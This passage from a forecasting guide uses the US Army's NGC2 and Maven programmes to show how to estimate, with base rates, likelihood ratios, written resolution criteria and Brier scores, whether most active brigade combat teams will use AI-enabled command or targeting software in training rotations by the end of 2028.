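| 4 | Users pay to renew it | Units prefer it to other spending | Routinely used | Lags | Headquarters buys for everyone, or renews from habit | Operations budgets, contract databases |
| 5 | Specific complaints from users | Somebody has tried it | Trialled; higher if they complain of over-reliance | Moves with use | Writers exaggerate faults to get money | Service journals, reporters at exercises |
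| 6 | Repeated finds in wreckage or combat video | The technology has reached the front | Fielded | Moves with use | Investigators choose odd wrecks; units post only hits | Wreckage studies, footage with launch totals |
| 7 | Independent test results | Ordinary troops can make it work | Trialled | Leads | The test was easy, or the software has changed since | Reports by test offices and auditors |
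| 8 | Standard training and doctrine | The force expects people to need it | Fielded | Leads | The course has few graduates | School catalogues, manuals, graduate numbers |
| 9 | Deliveries and accounts | Units have it | Fielded | Leads | Half a system counts as a whole one; accounts count as users | Fielding notices, service messages |
| 10 | Formal funding | Leaders intend to keep it | Announced | Leads | People quote a request as money in hand | Budget books, appropriations tables |
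| 11 | Contract awards and tenders | Somebody wants it | Announced | Leads | People quote ceilings as spending | Contract and tender databases |
| 12 | Speeches, parades and demonstrations | Leaders want an audience to notice it | Announced | Leads | These are publicity to begin with | Press offices, vendors, trade shows |

Even the top indicator can mislead. In September 2026 the US Army's III Armored Corps began handing in WIN-T, a battlefield network that the Army had started fielding in 2004. Its replacement is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which has four layers: radios and satellite links, servers, shared data, and applications. According to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026), the corps was getting only the first two. The AI is in the data and application layers, which will come later. An analyst who rated the corps as an AI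 user because it was giving up the old network would have been wrong.

Complaints can be more informative than praise. In July 2026 the Army tested NGC2 with the 4th Infantry Division in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the test and conversations with dozens of people, reports that soldiers found some of the AI applications useful. They also said equipment overheated and often lost its connection, and some cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. These details are good evidence that troops really tried the system, though only for ten days.

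Formal funding ranks tenth since it is weak evidence of what units are doing now. It matters more in a forecast, because a system without funding in 2027 is unlikely to be in most brigades by the end of 2028.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted that little work existed on how well long-range forecasts perform. The best military study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer and the book that O'Hanlon later graded himself. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, scoring forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

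The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. The result is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but the test was easy to pass. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a working, tested system, if a company sold one, or if a military used one even experimentally. Seven of nine assessors therefore rated the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout as entirely true, which would require only one army to have one such robot.

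Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption, because armies often wait for a war before fielding a technology. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they say may be a far more profound limitation. The readiness scale behind their main test does not cover the AI-specific problems that Browne and Bailey describe. The score of 0.87 is therefore good evidence that a predicted kind of military software will exist somewhere, but almost no evidence of how many brigades will use it.

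Forecasts with specific dates do much worse. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a technology forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. Under this rule, a forecast made in December 2026 for December 2028 would succeed if the event happened within about seven months of the predicted date.

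*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners of the chance that various statements were true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true about 57 percent of the time. They also leaned toward believing whatever the question proposed. When half of them judged a claim and the other half judged its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100.

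Friedman's surveys captured quick impressions, mostly about current facts, and none was specifically about AI adoption. Careful analysts may do better. Friedman notes that an earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found them too cautious. The lean toward yes still matters here because questions like "Will the Army adopt this?" encourage it. An analyst can reduce the effect by also estimating the chance that the Army will fall short and checking that the two estimates add up to 100 percent.

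### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their success rate can serve as a starting estimate. The choice of class can matter more than the evidence, but people often choose it quickly and then argue at length about the evidence.

GenAI.mil, Maven and the quick command-and-control programme that Plumb and Horowitz describe all reached large numbers of people within about two years. Given three successes out of three, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next similar programme succeeds at 80 percent. But this estimate is too high for a question about combat brigades. All three programmes are famous partly because they worked, GenAI.mil and Maven mostly ran on computers that staff already had, and success meant that people could use the software.

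A better reference class is command networks and software that the Army has to put into most of its combat brigades. A program succeeds if half of those brigades are using it within about three years of the first deliveries. Future Combat Systems failed outright. Its modern counterpart is C2 Fix, a package of commercial antennas, handheld devices and mapping software. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), C2 Fix reached three divisions and one further brigade, a little under a third of the active force, before the Army moved on to NGC2. Neither program succeeded, so the same rule gives a 25 percent chance of success. That estimate rests on only two cases, and C2 Fix is a doubtful one because the Army meant it as a stopgap.

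The Army's usual pace is a check on the forecast. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who runs the NGC2 effort, told Breaking Defense that getting a network to the whole Army has traditionally taken seven to ten years. If NGC2 spread steadily at that pace from the end of July 2026, between 24 and 35 percent of brigades would have it by the end of 2028. To reach half by then, the Army would have to move about one and a half to two times as fast as usual. Taylor was promoting a five-year plan, which looks better if the old pace looks slow, so the speedup needed may be smaller. A starting estimate of 25 percent is still reasonable.

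### A worked forecast

The question is whether, by 31 December 2028, at least half of the US Army's active brigade combat teams will use an AI-enabled targeting or command system in a combat training centre rotation. A brigade combat team has about 4,000 soldiers and is the Army's basic unit for combined-arms fighting. In a rotation, a visiting brigade fights a 14-day simulated battle against the centre's resident opposing force (White, 2026, *How the Army’s training ‘crucible’ bases are changing*).

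To update the starting estimate, the analyst gives each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if the answer turns out to be yes, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer turns out to be no. Suppose 80 percent of programmes that reach half the force have formal funding at this stage, compared with 40 percent of those that fall short. Formal funding then has a ratio of 2. The analyst turns the starting probability into odds (25 percent is 1 to 3), multiplies the odds by each ratio and turns the result back into a probability.

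| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds of yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from the reference class | – | 0.33 | 25% |
| Formal funding | 2 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Upkeep money | 1.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Standard training | 1.5 | 1.50 | 60% |
| No independent test results | 0.7 | 1.05 | 51% |

All five inputs are judgments. No dataset of past programmes exists from which to calculate them, and another careful analyst could choose different ones.

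NGC2 has real funding, but only part of it pays for AI. GAO counted $3.3 billion for NGC2 in the Army's fiscal 2026 request, of which $355 million, or 11 percent, was for the data and application layers. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft of the annual defence act would withhold half of the programme's development money until the Army reported to Congress.

The evidence for upkeep is that the Army expects to pay for software licences every year, and the evidence for training is the new Maven course. The last ratio is below 1 because good independent test results would make commanders more willing to rely on the software, and the forecast assumes that none are public. The Army's test command has written detailed reports on NGC2, including a favourable one, described by GAO, about an exercise in early 2026. These reports are not independent, because the command belongs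 to the service that wants the system. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) publishes its findings every year, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and these annual reports are the first place to look for independent results on Maven and NGC2. Good results for either would justify a ratio above 1.

### Why 51 percent is too high

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the true answer, and these clearly aren't. The Pentagon's decision to make Maven a permanent program led to a budget line, longer-term contracts and courses for its operators. An analyst who counts all three at full strength is partly counting that decision three times. New contracts can add to this double counting. In October 2026 the Army gave nine companies $93.6 million to build NGC2 applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies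 to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). Those awards probably come out of money that the funding ratio already covers.

A simple correction is to take the square root of the combined ratio, which halves the total update in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The four ratios multiply to 3.15, whose square root is 1.77. Multiplying by 1.77 raises the odds from 0.33 to 0.59, a probability of about 37 percent.

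Halving is also a judgment. Someone who treated funding, upkeep and training as a single piece of evidence would apply the ratio of 2 once, then the 0.7, and get 32 percent. Someone who thought they overlapped only slightly would get an estimate in the forties. Any answer above 51 percent would need evidence that isn't in the calculation.

The next table changes one input at a time. "No effect" means a ratio of 1.

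| Change | Ratios at full strength | Update halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 37% |
| Start at 15 percent | 36% | 24% |
| Start at 35 percent | 63% | 49% |
| Formal funding has no effect | 34% | 29% |
| Upkeep money has no effect | 41% | 33% |
| Standard training has no effect | 41% | 33% |
| Missing test results have no effect | 60% | 41% |

The forecast depends most on the starting estimate. Moving that estimate ten points in either direction shifts the halved forecast by about ten points or more, while removing any single piece of evidence shifts it by eight at most. Among the ratios, the one for formal funding matters most. An analyst with one more day should therefore look for more past Army networks to add to the reference class before refining the ratio for training courses.

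The Army's plans provide a separate check. The 4th Infantry Division received all four layers for the July test. The fiscal 2027 budget request would equip two divisions, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27*, and ExecutiveGov reports a target of two to three a year. If the Army kept to that pace, five or six of its 11 divisions would have the system by the end of September 2028. If brigades are spread evenly across divisions, that is about 14 to 17 brigades, and the threshold in the question is 16. Those brigades would also have to complete a rotation with the system before the end of the year.

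If only NGC2 counted, almost everything would have to go to plan for the answer to be yes, and a forecast of perhaps 15 percent would be more sensible. The main reason to stay near 37 percent is that Maven also counts under the wording, and it is easier to spread because it needs no new radios.

### Writing criteria that a stranger can apply

The question's wording leaves a lot open, and each gap could reverse the answer. A usable version would settle the following points before anyone gives a probability.

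- **Which brigades.** The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists 31 active brigade combat teams, while the Congressional Research Service (2024) counted 32. Half of either comes to 16 brigades, so the question should use 16 and keep that number even if the Army later disbands a brigade. It should also include brigades under new names, because the Army plans to turn all 14 of its active infantry brigades into "mobile" ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Mobile Brigade Combat Team (MBCT)* (2026).
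- **Which systems.** Maven Smart System counts, and so does NGC2 if the brigade has the data and application layers. Any other targeting or command software counts if a model trained on data produces some of its output. Drones don't count by themselves. White reports that a recent rotation in Germany used almost 2,000 uncrewed aircraft, up from about 400, and people can fly most such aircraft by hand.
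- **What use means.** Brigade staff must use the model's output to plan, to choose targets or to track the enemy on several days of the rotation. A demonstration by company staff doesn't count.
- **Which exercises.** Only 14-day brigade rotations at the Army's four combat training centres count, and only if they end between 1 January 2026 and 31 December 2028. Each brigade counts once. Rotations by National Guard and foreign brigades don't count. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, told senators that the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Saudi Arabia had all sent forces to the American centres.
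- **Who decides, and from what.** A named person who made no forecast decides by 30 June 2029, using Army documents, audits and press reports that identify the brigade.

The July 2026 test shows why the rule on exercises matters. AFCEA reported that nearly 9,000 soldiers from six brigades used NGC2 in it. If the test counted as a rotation and all six were combat brigades, the Army would already be more than a third of the way to 16. But it lasted ten days, its purpose was to try out the technology, and some of the six may have been artillery, aviation or support brigades. Excluding the test is the better choice, and that choice has to be made now, before anyone knows which side it will help.

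If 20 brigades use Maven but the Army names only nine of them, a judge applying the rule on evidence strictly would answer no. The question should therefore let the judge accept an official total without a list of names, and declare the question void if there is too little evidence to decide. A forecaster should also write down the chance of a void result. Ten percent seems about right for the US Army, and the chance would be far higher for China.

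### Dates for revision

Choosing the dates in advance stops an analyst from revising the forecast only when a dramatic story appears. It also helps to write down beforehand how much each result would change the forecast. Each estimate below starts from 37 percent and changes one thing.

| When | What to check | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fiscal 2028 budget request | Whether the Army has published which units get NGC2 in which year | At least 16 brigades equipped by mid-2028: 47% | Fewer than 10: 23% |
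| October 2027 | Whether I Corps, the Army's Pacific formation, has all four layers | Yes: 47% | No: 26% |
| January 2028 | How many brigades have met the criteria | Eight or more: 54% | Three or fewer: 19% |

GAO recommended the unit-by-unit schedule in August 2026 because the Army had none beyond fiscal 2027, and the Pentagon agreed. The Army hopes to meet the I Corps date, but the corps commander would not promise it. "Scaling and speed up is based on resources available," he said in October (Ceder 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). GAO puts the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division at over $1 billion, so a cut in the NGC2 budget should count as a bad result whenever it comes.

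In a large war, brigades would go to the front instead of the training centres, so AI use could rise sharply while the count of rotations stalled. The analyst should note that risk beside the forecast without changing the question. A second question about brigades in combat would cover the AI use that the first one misses.

Each entry in the record needs the date, the probability, the ratios behind it and the original document for each piece of evidence, because few people accurately remember two years later what they believed or why.

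### Scoring the result

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 37 percent scores 0.40 if the answer is yes and 0.14 if it is no. Someone who always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25.

Answering 50 percent to every question gives a score of 0.25, which is harder to beat than it looks. Lower scores are better, and participants in Friedman's study averaged 0.280, with 68 percent doing worse than 0.25. A randomly chosen group that spent about two minutes reading about other officials' overconfidence averaged 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 average for the rest but still worse than 0.25. The improvement came almost entirely from giving less extreme probabilities.

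One question can't show whether a forecaster is any good. If the answer is no, someone who carelessly said 5 percent will score better than someone who carefully said 37. A better test uses many questions, such as whether five brigades will meet the criteria by the end of 2027, whether Maven will pass 200,000 users by September 2028, and whether Ukraine will publish the share of its drones that carry AI guidance. Questions about the same programme tend to come out the same way, so an analyst learns much less from ten questions about NGC2 than from ten about different countries and kinds of software.

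A forecast that changes over time should be scored by its average squared error over the whole period. Suppose an analyst says 37 percent for the first year and 60 percent for the second, and the answer is yes. The average is 0.28, compared with 0.40 for an analyst who stayed at 37 percent. Averaging rewards early changes of mind and prevents people from claiming credit for a correct forecast made in the last week. The score should also be compared with that of a simple rule, such as always answering with the base rate. An analyst whose detailed work can't beat the rule should use it instead.

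### Common failures

Forecasters often change the definition of adoption after they know the result, and the written criteria are there to prevent that. By 2028 an Army spokesman could truthfully say that most brigades "have NGC2" if units with only the radios and servers count, and an enthusiast could accept that as a yes. Even if 16 brigades used Maven every day, a sceptic could object that real AI would pick the targets itself.

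Treating silence as absence is a subtler mistake, because silence is strong evidence only if the organisation would probably have spoken. Suppose a press office publicises 90 percent of the exercises in which a brigade uses AI. If it publishes nothing about one exercise, the likelihood ratio for use is 0.1, which is strong evidence that the brigade didn't use AI. If it publicised only 5 percent, the ratio would be 0.95, and the silence would be almost no evidence. The same applies to tests. GAO could read Army evaluation reports on NGC2 that an outsider might not know about, so a lack of public results doesn't show that nobody tested the system. This is also why the worked forecast uses a mild ratio of 0.7.

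The easiest error to make is counting the same announcement more than once. On 29 July 2026, Army leaders announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) carried the phrase "ready to scale" two days later, and Military Times (2026) repeated it on 4 August. If the announcement deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.3, counting it once raises the forecast from 37 percent to 43. Counting the announcement, the release and the news story separately raises it to 57 percent, so that a yes looks more likely than a no even though there are no new facts. DefenseScoop's article appeared in the same week but should count separately, because its reporter had spoken to the soldiers and some of what they described was bad news.
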